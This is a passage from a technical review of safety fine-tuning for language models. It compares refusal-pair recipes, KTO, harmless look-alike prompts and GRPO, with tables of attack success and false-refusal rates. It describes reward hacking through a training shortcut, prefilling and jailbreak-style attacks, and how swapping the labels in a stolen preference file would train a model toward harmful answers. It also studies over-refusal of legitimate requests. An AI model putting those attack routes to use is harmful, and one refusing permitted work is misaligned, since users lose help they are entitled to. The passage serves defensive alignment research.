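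The difference may come partly from how specific the refusals are, not only from who wrote them. In the report's example, someone asks how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written refusal is a general apology that invites another question and would fit any request. The model's own refusal says that it can't give steps for creating computer viruses. The earlier results on template refusals suggest that training on refusals that name the request is less likely to make the model refuse everything. To separate the two explanations, Bilibili would have had to compare the model's refusals with equally specific human-written ones.

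Bilibili adopted the self-generated refusals and trained on more than 100,000 pairs, which also covered writing and instruction following. The model's average score on an internal test rose from 2.30 to 2.32 out of 3, although its score on knowledge questions fell from 2.22 to 2.12. These results fit the claim that the method Bilibili chose caused little forgetting.

A model trained on its own refusals may still learn less than it could from the instruction that produced them. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a model given a safety instruction as the teacher for the same model without it. (The safety tax is the loss of other abilities that safety training can cause.) On 500 harmful examples, it compares the two models' next-token probabilities as the uninstructed model writes answers. After supervised fine-tuning on self-written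 responses, a substantial gap remained between the trained model and the teacher.

The proposed remedy is to have the model write its own answer and to correct it at every token using the teacher's probabilities. The correction is almost zero where the two agree and large where they differ widely, for example if the model opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and the teacher does so 5% of the time. The developer needs neither a stored refusal nor a stored harmful answer, so this is an attractive alternative to building pairs for all-harmful prompts. It can work only if the instruction makes the model behave safely on the prompt in question.

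### Testing seven recipes for pairs

*More is Less* provides the most direct comparison of ways to make safety pairs. It covers six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model was trained with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and only the source of the pairs varied.

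Three recipes used the model's own answer as the rejected response. The preferred response was the human-chosen answer from the original dataset in one, GPT-4o's answer in another, and a larger open model's answer in the third. In three other recipes, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool generated by the model alone, by all six models, or by eleven models including GPT-4o. The seventh recipe used the dataset's original human-labelled pairs.

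The test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Preferred / rejected | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen / own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o / own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
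| Larger model / own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best / worst of six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best / worst of eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Best / worst of own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. With only 100 requests, small gaps such as 1% against 3% mean little, but pairs with GPT-4o's answers gave rates at least 29 points higher for every model. The strict threshold doesn't explain this difference, since the average harmfulness rating was also higher with GPT-4o's answers (3.5 against 1.8). Another run with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data gave a similar pattern.

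The choice of recipe had little effect on general ability. When the researchers built pairs from UltraFeedback prompts instead, each model's average on five tests of knowledge and reasoning varied by at most two points between recipes. A developer who checked only such tests would have no reason to suspect a problem with the data.

Training loss was misleading too. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, but it stayed fairly high and fell slowly when the model itself wrote both the preferred and rejected answers. *More is Less* interprets the fast drop as reward hacking, in which a model meets its training objective through an unintended shortcut, here perhaps GPT-4o's style.

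The simple classifier easily separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own, but its scores for the self-generated pairs overlapped. Across all models and recipes, attack success was lowest at a moderate level of separability. Training on pairs that the classifier could hardly separate led to higher attack success, perhaps because their labels were inconsistent or the two answers hardly differed in safety.

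The researchers then looked for the shortcut in the pairs with human-chosen answers. One model's attack success rate started at 51%. It was 49% when they matched the average length of the two sides, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these features explains the failure, so the shortcut remains a plausible guess.

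### Another reading of the results

Besides mixing authorship, the three worst recipes all rejected the model's own answer automatically, and the paper reports no check that this answer was harmful. All six models had already been trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of those answers were probably refusals. If GPT-4o also refused, both answers in the pair were refusals, and DPO lowered the probability of the model's own. The human-chosen answers could do more damage. Duan and colleagues found that many preferred answers in safety datasets are harmful, so some pairs may have taught a model to prefer a harmful answer to its own refusal.

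Averaged over the six models, attack success rates ranged from 14% to 28% for the four recipes in which a person or a reward model compared the answers, and from 54% to 57% for the three without such a check. Training on answers from the pool of eleven models, which included GPT-4o, still gave an average of 22%, so including answers from a stronger model can't by itself explain a rate above 50%. Training on the human-labelled pairs, which contained no text from the models being trained, gave an average of 26%.

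The effect of mixing authors is therefore probably closer to the gap between 14% for a model's own ranked answers and 22% or 28% for the ranked pools. That gap is still a good reason to prefer a single author. A cleaner test would pair GPT-4o's refusals only with the model's own answers that a judge had confirmed as harmful. The paper mentions a version that adds a reward model to the GPT-4o recipe, but its full table of safety results doesn't include it. The table also has no row for the models before DPO, so the worst recipes may have made the models less safe or merely failed to improve them.

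Using the model's own answers on both sides is no guarantee of success, as the failed DPO run in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* shows.

### Too similar or too different

Razin and colleagues found that training on similar responses, which their CHES score detects, can make the preferred one less likely. *More is Less* found problems with responses that are easy to tell apart. These results don't necessarily conflict, because responses can differ in more than one way. The developer wants the two responses to differ in what they do for the user but not in style. A refusal and a harmful answer by the same author differ in this way, whereas a GPT-4o refusal and a small model's refusal differ in style but have the same effect.

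Each way of making a pair adds some unwanted difference, or removes too much of the wanted one.

| Source of the contrast | What else may differ |
|---|---|
| Adversarial prompting | Traces of the adversarial wording |
| Less guarded model | Style, length and technical skill |
| Opposing instructions | The tone that each instruction produces |
| Minimal revision | Very little, so the two gradients may overlap |

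Minimal revision also limits what DPO compares. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and each token's term depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to that point. If a developer removes a dangerous step that begins at token 150, the original and revised answers share their first 149 tokens, and the terms for those tokens cancel in the DPO loss. DPO then compares only what follows, which focuses training on the dangerous step. But the pair contains no information about whether the model should have begun the answer at all. The training updates that separate the two endings can also make the shared opening less likely, so the preferred answer can still lose probability.

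The classifier test needs adapting for dangerous prompts. Refusals usually contain phrases such as "I can't", so even a crude classifier will separate them from harmful answers, regardless of who wrote either. A more useful check would compare responses of the same kind. If a classifier can tell refusals by whoever wrote the preferred responses from refusals by whoever wrote the rejected ones, the pairs contain a stylistic shortcut. Having one model write both responses removes most of that shortcut.

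### Harmful answers the model would never give

Every DPO pair starts with the same weight, whether the rejected answer is common or almost impossible. As a toy example, suppose that on an all-harmful prompt the model refuses 9% of the time, gives its usual harmful answer 90% of the time, and gives a harmful answer in another model's style 1% of the time. Each probability is proportional to e raised to a score. Training on a pair raises the preferred answer's score by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 1.

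| Training step | Refusal | Usual harmful answer | Borrowed harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 90.0% | 1.0% |
| Raise the refusal only | 21.2% | 77.9% | 0.9% |
| Prefer the refusal to the borrowed answer | 21.3% | 78.4% | 0.3% |
| Prefer the refusal to the usual answer | 41.8% | 56.5% | 1.7% |

Pairing the refusal with the borrowed answer has almost the same effect as raising the probability of the refusal alone. This also holds when the model already refuses 99% of the time and gives its usual harmful answer with a probability of 0.9%. Either method lowers the probability of that answer to 0.33%, while pairing the refusal with the usual answer lowers it to 0.12%. If no other effects mattered, a developer with only borrowed harmful answers might as well use SFT.

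The toy model leaves out the fact that training against an answer also affects similar answers. A borrowed answer can therefore help if it resembles what the model would write under attack, which depends on both the model being trained and the model that wrote the borrowed answer.

A long answer can be hard for a model to start but easy to continue. Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens, and the model would choose the first one only once in a million tries. If each later token has a probability of 50%, the model will continue quite readily once a prefilling attack supplies the beginning. Even an answer that the model would almost never start can therefore teach it something about the later tokens, where DOOR trained the model to stop.

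There is a cost to pushing down text that is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured it on Pythia-410M, a small model, with Anthropic's preference data. DPO lowered the log probability of the rejected responses by 26.4 on average, but it also lowered that of the preferred responses by 11.9 and that of unrelated responses by 27.6. The paper's remedy multiplies the rejected response's log ratio by a gate:

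σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The gate is 0.018 when s is 0.02, which nearly eliminates the push, and 0.92 when s is 0.15. In the same test with the gate, preferred responses rose by 1.2 instead of falling, and unrelated ones fell less, by 1.4.

For the 200-token answer above, s is about 0.47, so the gate stays fully open even though the model would begin this way only once in a million times. The gate would suppress text that is surprising throughout, as a borrowed answer in a style unlike the model's own might be, and keep an answer that is unlikely only at the beginning. That may be the right behaviour for dangerous prompts, but the experiments used ordinary preference data.

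Another remedy is to train the model with SFT on both responses first, so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely when DPO begins. In the same comparison, the preferred responses still fell by 12.2. On dangerous prompts, this remedy would also teach the model to give harmful answers before teaching it not to.

Other work suggests that rejected responses matter mainly for unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's gradient into a part that raises preferred responses and a part that lowers rejected ones. The lowering part had no clear effect of its own on the model's target behaviour for inputs like the training data, but it did have an effect on different inputs late in training. The paper suggests that this may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. Jailbreaks are often unlike the training prompts, so using a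 harmful answer as the rejected response might help there even when it changes nothing on the plain request. This is an extrapolation, because the paper compared win rates and did not test attacks.

A model may also learn one response in a manufactured pair better than the other. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* reports that models often learn unevenly from the two responses and that this makes them less safe. Its method adjusts how strongly each response counts. Such an imbalance seems likely when the refusal is familiar to the model and the harmful answer is not.

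A model that already refuses reliably may learn little from any preference pair. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that the same safety pairs helped more after temporarily disabling the parts of the model that its refusals depended on. For a prompt that draws only refusals, the model's existing tendency to refuse may therefore be as much of an obstacle as the missing response.

### The hazard of a stored answer

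An attacker who obtains a file of preference pairs can swap the labels and use the same DPO loss to train a model towards the harmful answers and away from the refusals. Encrypting the file and limiting access to it reduce the risk, but every copy made during training needs the same protection.

Generation also produces more harmful text than the dataset needs. If five models each give one harmful answer to each of 10,000 prompts and the developer keeps one answer per prompt, the other 40,000 remain unless someone deletes them. If the developer retrained a copy of a model to comply with these prompts, that copy can be more dangerous than the stored answers because it can also answer new prompts.

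How dangerous a harmful response is depends on its topic and source. A response from a public model adds little risk, because an attacker could get it from that model directly. If the developer's unreleased model is more capable, its response may contain information that no public model can provide. Adversarially prompting the developer's best model therefore produces the most relevant training data, but on weapons questions that data is also the most dangerous.

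A developer can avoid some of this by keeping only the opening of a harmful answer, stopping after the model agrees to help but before it gives any dangerous detail. The model usually chooses between refusing and complying in those first words, so a pair that contrasts a refusal with this opening should still train that choice. But harmful and helpful answers open in much the same way, so this could cause false refusals, as DOOR's shortest cut-off answers may have done. Training on openings also can't teach the model to stop later in an answer, when an attacker has already supplied the first steps.

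If the model writes its answers during training, as in self-distillation, the developer can also discard each one after the update, provided that the training software doesn't log it. None of the experiments described here varied the amount of dangerous detail in the rejected answers, so they can't show how much safety a developer would lose by leaving it out. A developer can test this with complete answers for insults or petty fraud, but testing it for a pathogen would require creating the very text the developer is trying to avoid.

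## Using harmless prompts as the contrast

A developer who doesn't want to create a dangerous answer, even for a test, can change the prompt instead of the response. The training data then includes the dangerous prompt with a refusal and a similar but harmless prompt with a helpful answer. All of the responses are safe to store.

Data that use harmless prompts as the contrast can teach a model when to refuse, but not which harmful answers to avoid, because they contain no harmful answers. For example, they teach the model nothing new about how to stop once an attacker has written the first words of a harmful reply.

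### One pair of prompts in three losses

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives a mild example. In the harmful prompt, the user asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. In the harmless one, the user asks how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet legally and securely. The developer can collect a refusal for the first prompt, and both a helpful answer and a needless refusal for the second. The needless refusal is easy to get by instructing the model to refuse, as Neuwinger and colleagues did.

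| Loss | Burglary request | Lawful request |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Refusal | Helpful answer |
| KTO | Refusal, labelled good | Helpful answer, labelled good; needless refusal, labelled bad |
| DPO | Nothing, for lack of a second response | Helpful answer preferred to the needless refusal |

With SFT, the model learns to give both good responses, but nothing in the loss directly penalises refusing the lawful request.

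KTO can penalise a refusal of the lawful request by labelling it bad. With two good responses, one bad one and λ_D at 1, the recommended weight λ_U is between 1.33 and 2. The ratio used to set this weight was undefined for refusals alone. The reference point also becomes more informative. In a batch of just the refusal and the helpful answer, KTO swaps the two responses and measures how much more likely each has become after the wrong prompt. Suppose the helpful answer has a log ratio of −4 after the burglary request. If the refusal's log ratio after the lawful request is still 0, the average is −2, which KTO replaces with 0. If it has risen to 20, the average is 8. A developer can therefore treat a rising reference point as a possible sign that refusals are spreading to harmless prompts.

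DPO can use only the lawful request. It can't compare refusals of the two prompts, because β log Z(x) cancels only between responses to the same prompt. Training on harmless prompts alone is also risky, because using DPO to disprefer their refusals weakens refusals of harmful requests outside the training data, according to *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026). Another loss, such as an added SFT term, therefore has to train the refusal of the burglary request.

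### The Singlish study

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, compared all three losses on SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages. The model had no explicit safety training, and they wanted to stop it from producing toxic replies in Singlish. They put comments from Singaporean web forums into prompt templates, such as a request to continue the conversation. Half of the 25,000 training examples had toxic prompts and half had harmless ones.

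The test used 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless prompts. Each toxic prompt had two responses, a toxic one from SEA-Lion and a refusal from GPT-4o. Each harmless prompt had only SEA-Lion's response, so DPO could use only the toxic prompts, while KTO could use both.

| Training | Refusals of toxic prompts | False refusals | Toxic replies to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
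| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| KTO, both kinds of prompt | 76.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| SFT, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then KTO on both kinds | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that KTO outperforms DPO, but the harmless prompts added to KTO's training data explain the gain better than the KTO loss does. When both methods had only toxic prompts, KTO caused more false refusals than DPO (30.6% against 24.0%). KTO's rate fell to 1.0% only when the harmless prompts were added. DPO never received equivalent data, although needless refusals of the harmless prompts would have been easy to generate as rejected responses. Neuwinger and colleagues did give DPO such pairs, and on their main test false refusals fell below the SFT level for all three models.

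KTO's remaining advantage is convenience, since it can use a harmless prompt with one answer as it is. Even that helped little here, because after SFT alone the model already refused 98.5% of toxic prompts, with only 1.2% false refusals.

KTO's loss and rewards converged much faster when it was trained on toxic prompts alone than on both toxic and harmless prompts. With only toxic prompts, refusing everything is enough to lower the loss. A developer could easily mistake the faster convergence for better training.

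There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. After SFT and KTO, the model refused 99.6% of the toxic prompts, yet a toxicity classifier flagged 8.7% of its replies to them. So at least 8.3% of the replies counted as both refusals and toxic, which means that differences of a point or two in the last column mean little. The researchers also dropped ten of their 21 templates from the harmless half, because those templates often drew toxic replies even with harmless comments. A model could therefore learn to refuse any prompt that uses one of those ten templates. If the harmless test prompts left them out too, as seems likely, the 1.0% wouldn't reflect this.

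KTO without SFT trained unsteadily, with a sudden jump in KL divergence. Lim and colleagues blamed the reference point and proposed a variant, KTO-S, that replaces r − z₀ in the KTO loss with

r + S · z₀

where S is 1 if the reward r is positive and −1 if it is negative. Take two good responses with rewards of 10, one in a batch where z₀ is 5 and the other where it is 10. With β at 0.1, KTO gives them gradient weights of 0.0235 and 0.0250, so the response gets more weight where the model has drifted further from the reference model. KTO-S gives 0.0149 and 0.0105.

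This change might also help with near-identical refusals, where z₀ rises along with the reward. If both reach 20, KTO's weight is still at its starting value of 0.025, but KTO-S would reduce it to 0.0018 and let training level off. Nobody seems to have tried this. As a side effect, the correction makes an example's value jump when its reward crosses 0. With z₀ at 20, the value of a good response rises from 0.12 to 0.88.

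In the Singlish experiment, KTO-S made training steadier, with smaller swings in KL divergence. After SFT, however, its false refusal rate was 4.1%, compared with 1.0% for ordinary KTO, and its other results were nearly the same. Without SFT, the two methods scored within about a point of each other. The study gives no reason to expect fewer false refusals from KTO-S than from ordinary KTO.

### How similar the harmless prompt should be

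The harmless Singlish prompts shared a dialect and some templates with the toxic ones, but not their topics. A toy example shows why a closer match might help. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is the sum of two weights that start at 0, one for the topic of office filing cabinets and one for the intent to steal. Training on a refusal adds 1 to the weight of every feature in the prompt, and training on a helpful answer subtracts 1.

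| Training data | Topic weight | Intent weight | Burglary request | Lawful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the burglary request | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, plus an answer about hurricanes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same refusal, plus an answer to the lawful request | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hurricane question has neither feature, so answering it leaves both weights unchanged. Answering the lawful request cancels the weight on the topic and leaves the weight on the intent. But it also lowers the burglary request's total from 2 to 1, so using a harmless prompt that closely matches the dangerous one may make the model somewhat less safe.

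*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this with real models. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training prompt to remove the harmful intent while keeping as much of the wording as possible. The researchers then checked that GPT-4o would answer the new prompt, and tried again if it wouldn't. A Llama 3 model without safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts at first. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them, as well as 96% of looser versions that shared only the general subject.

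The researchers then combined the refusals with helpful answers to either about 22,000 ordinary instructions or just 248 of the matched harmless prompts. JailbreakBench and HEx-PHI are additional test sets, and only the harmless half of JailbreakBench appears here.

| Measure | Before training | With ordinary instructions | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals, JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% |
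| False refusals, hard part of OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusals of GSM8K mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, HEx-PHI | 84.5% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched prompts worked much better with about a ninetieth of the data, but they also let more attacks through, and the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests on two tests. On a set of everyday chat requests, false refusals rose from 21% with the closest matches to 60% with the loosest, while attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. The toy model predicts this trade-off.

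The SFT model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which is surprising because its training included thousands of ordinary instructions. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the same instructions refused none of the problems, so the 96% probably reflects something about the SFT run. The gap persisted on OR-Bench, at 98% against 57%. The researchers counted refusals by keywords, which probably overstates attack success.

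Other tests of harmless look-alikes gave smaller or less consistent gains. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added 250 look-alikes from XSTest to an SFT mix of 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 53% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 34%, but Llama-3-8B stayed at 59%. Safety hardly changed. The weaker effect could be because the look-alikes made up only about 1% of the data, or because they weren't modelled on the harmful prompts in the mix.

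Adding a separate stage before SFT worked better. This stage trains the model's internal representations so that harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes move apart, and its main loss needs no responses. Qwen then answered 71% of the OR-Bench prompts and Llama 85%, with similar safety. The drawback was some loss of knowledge. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a richer mix of 200 refusals, 200 ordinary examples and 100 look-alikes. Its models had already had safety training, so this is closer to the situation of a developer whose prompts draw only refusals. Plain SFT raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 26% to 66%. The model's score stayed at 96% on one safety test and fell from 99.8% to 97.9% on another. On Gemma-7B,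 the same training lowered the share of hard prompts answered from 62% to 58%, although results on XSTest improved.

Chen and colleagues trace the remaining false refusals to the gradients. Refusals are repetitive, so training on different harmful prompts pushes the model in much the same direction. On a look-alike prompt, this direction is closer to the gradient for refusing than to the gradient for answering. Their method, GOAL, finds the ten strongest directions in the refusal gradients and removes them from the updates for look-alike prompts. It also separates the internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. With GOAL, Llama answered 77% of the hard prompts and Gemma 70%.

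Chen and colleagues also considered directly reducing the overlap with the refusal gradient on look-alike prompts, but computing that gradient requires refusals of harmless prompts, which ordinary SFT data don't contain. DPO and KTO can include such refusals as bad responses, which makes them promising here, but Chen and colleagues did not compare GOAL with either method.

### Boundary-aware self-distillation

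López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, built both training and test data from matched prompts. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same political topics. A generator takes a harmful prompt and writes two new prompts, one harmless and one harmful, about a single event or institution. For example, both may concern the Australian Border Force and 2020 refugee policy. The harmless prompt is a question about the agency's role, and the harmful one is a request to argue that its enforcement was malicious. The generator varies how clear-cut the harmful request is, so some pairs are close to the boundary between harmful and harmless.

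The model being trained writes the responses. For harmful prompts, it gets an instruction to refuse, and a classifier called WildGuard checks that it did. A single attempt left 19.9% of the main set of harmful prompts without an accepted refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%. For harmless prompts, the model answers without special instructions. One version of the harmless data was also checked with WildGuard to remove needless refusals, but this brought no significant further improvement.

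Training uses SFT on the refusals. On the harmless answers, it minimises the KL divergence between the reference model's next-token probabilities and the trained model's. This keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts, where that behaviour was already acceptable.

In the run with repeated attempts, training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate on harmful political prompts from 9% to 85% and cut unsafe responses on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. But false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. In several runs that added ordinary harmless prompts, false refusals on XSTest were only 9% to 13% at the end of training, but unsafe responses were 18% or 19%. Much of the apparent safety gain had probably come from refusing anything that looked suspicious.

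López-Ávila and colleagues then tested the effect of about 5,000 harmless prompts from the matched pairs, using 1,539 new pairs built in the same way. The first row below compares training with and without the harmless prompts after four passes through the data. The other rows come from a separate comparison after twelve passes, which used the checked answers and included a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

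| Comparison | False refusals of harmless prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, four passes | 32.9% to 4.2% | 91.9% to 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, twelve passes | 53.0% to 4.6% | 90.6% to 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, twelve passes | 82.0% to 28.7% | 85.3% to 81.0% |

In the first comparison, the model gave about 443 fewer needless refusals but also refused about 64 fewer harmful requests. Gaining about seven useful answers for each missed refusal is a good tradeoff if the harm is a slanted essay, but not if it is a recipe for a nerve agent.

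The gain also did not extend to XSTest, where false refusals in the twelve-pass comparison stayed at 13.2% for Qwen and rose slightly for the other model, from 18.0% to 19.2%. To reduce those, the researchers needed other harmless data, such as nearly 12,000 innocent prompts with dangerous-sounding words. In one comparison, replacing another model's answers to ordinary prompts with checked answers from Qwen itself also lowered XSTest false refusals, from 15.2% to 5.2%, though both the source and the checking changed.

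The model may also have learned to answer questions and refuse commands, a simpler rule than the intended boundary. In both of the paper's printed examples, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command to argue for something. The test pairs came from the same generator, so a model using this rule could score well. The lack of improvement on XSTest fits this explanation, but it also fits a model that learned a real boundary only within politics. A test with harmless commands and harmful questions could distinguish between the two explanations.

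### Writing useful harmless prompts

A harmless prompt adds little if the model would never refuse it. *The Safety Operator* (2026) found that models almost never refuse prompts with an openly protective purpose, such as explaining how to prevent a crime with security measures. Its pairs therefore share sensitive keywords and make the harmless purpose less obvious, which raised the false refusal rate to 18–20%. The lawful filing-cabinet request might be too easy, but models refused requests like it after one-sided training, so a developer should measure false refusals both before and after refusal training.

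Harmless prompts that match an attack's form can matter as much as those that match its topic. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses prompts that make harmless requests with the role play and hypothetical framing of a jailbreak. The model answers each prompt four times, and one answer that isn't a refusal becomes the training target. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the method kept 91% of the prompts.

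False refusals must be concentrated in certain prompts, because about 9% of the prompts drew only refusals. If every prompt had the same refusal rate, four refusals in a row would occur for only about one prompt in a thousand. The method discards the prompts that drew only refusals, even though these are where the model most needs a helpful example. An instruction to answer, or repeated attempts like those of López-Ávila and colleagues, could recover some of them.

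The hardest choice is how the two prompts should differ. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the borderline example of a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. A good answer contains much of what a thief would want to know. If a pair differs only in the user's stated purpose, the model may learn to trust that purpose, and a thief can then claim to own a shop. That risk is acceptable for shoplifting, but for a nerve agent the harmless prompt should call for different information, such as how hospitals treat exposure, so that the answer is safe whoever asks.

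## Reinforcement learning when every response gets the same score

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training and a judge scores each one. The developer doesn't have to write harmful answers, and can delete any the model produces after using them in training. But a widely used method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), trains the model by comparing responses to the same prompt, so a prompt provides no contrast to learn from when its responses are all refusals or all harmful.

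### How GRPO turns scores into updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response with score r gets an advantage:

A = (r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training raises the probability of every token in a response if the response's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits the size of each update, and a KL term keeps the model near the reference model. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO, an older method, trains to estimate one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO therefore often uses far more samples per prompt.

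Suppose a group has eight responses, and a judge gives each refusal a 1 and each harmful answer a 0.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each refusal | Advantage of each harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 refusals | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 7 refusals, 1 harmful answer | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 1 refusal, 7 harmful answers | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 harmful answers | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

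If only one response in a group scores differently from the others, training strongly reinforces or discourages it. When all the responses get the same score, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) With zero advantages, training neither reinforces a group of eight refusals nor corrects a group of eight harmful answers.

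*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training, concludes from this arithmetic that prompts with equal scores are redundant and drops them. That makes sense if the model already refuses well, but dropping a prompt for which every answer is harmful leaves that behavior uncorrected.

### What changes when the advantages are zero

The model can still change on such a prompt, because some versions of GRPO also include an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over more responses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, analyse a prompt on which the model can reach only harmful responses. The bonus and the KL term then pull the model towards probabilities proportional to

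π_ref(y|x)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Here λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the two terms. If they are equal, α is 0.5, and three harmful answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 move towards 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the model's answers become more varied but no safer. In their training runs on difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe responses stayed high while the responses became more diverse in meaning.

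The same formula suggests a risk for prompts that draw only refusals. If a model gives one stock refusal 99% of the time and one harmful answer 1% of the time, the two terms pull the harmful answer's probability towards 9%. Harmful answers would start to appear in the sampled groups before reaching that level, and their low scores would then make them less likely. Chen and colleagues did not study this case.

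Equal-score groups also weaken the signal from other prompts. Zhai and Wang (2026) point out in *Selective Rollout* that the loss averages over all responses in the batch. If half of the responses have an advantage of zero, the gradient from the rest is half as large as it would be if the zero-advantage responses were left out.

Groups in which every response gets the same score are common. In a preliminary safety study by Chen and colleagues, all eight responses were unsafe in half of the groups. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports equal-score groups in 59% of the steps of a mathematics run, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late.

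### Remedies from mathematics

Most of the evidence for remedies comes from mathematics, where an equal-score group mainly wastes computing time. *DAPO* (2025) discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples new ones until the batch is full. Training reached the same performance faster with this resampling than without it. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the resampling increased the computation per step and hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked.

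Resampling would require many responses on prompts that a model nearly always refuses. If 1% of answers are harmful, filling a batch with 64 mixed groups of eight takes about 6,600 responses. The filter also selects for judging errors. In the earlier example of a judge that wrongly flags 2% of refusals, nearly four in five of the groups passing the filter would contain no harmful answer, and the mislabeled refusal would usually get the −2.65.

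Zhai and Wang describe GRESO, a method that uses scores from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts will be uninformative, and skips them before generating responses. If dangerous prompts are skipped, developers can't see when refusals start to fail, so they should still sample those prompts occasionally. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave mixed scores. This greatly reduced the number of equal-score groups and sped up early learning, but accuracy eventually levelled off at the same point as without replay.

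Sampling more answers is a better fit for prompts that draw mostly harmful ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO's fixed group size for discarding the hardest prompts, and spends more samples on them instead. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) sample eight answers first. If all are wrong, they add two at a time until one is right or the budget runs out. This increased the share of problems with at least one right answer by 26%. Their full method, which also trains on fewer of the sampled answers, cut total computation by about 48%. More samples don't help if a model never refuses a prompt, but if it refuses 5% of the time, going from eight samples to 16 raises the chance of finding a refusal from 34% to 56%.

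A different baseline can make the advantages non-zero. For groups that are still all right or all wrong, Zhang and colleagues replace the group mean with

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

where c is the number of right answers among n. Eight refusals out of eight give a baseline of 0.9, so each refusal scores 0.1 above it. Eight harmful answers give 0.1, so each scores 0.1 below. A baseline shared across prompts has a similar effect, as it did in DRO.

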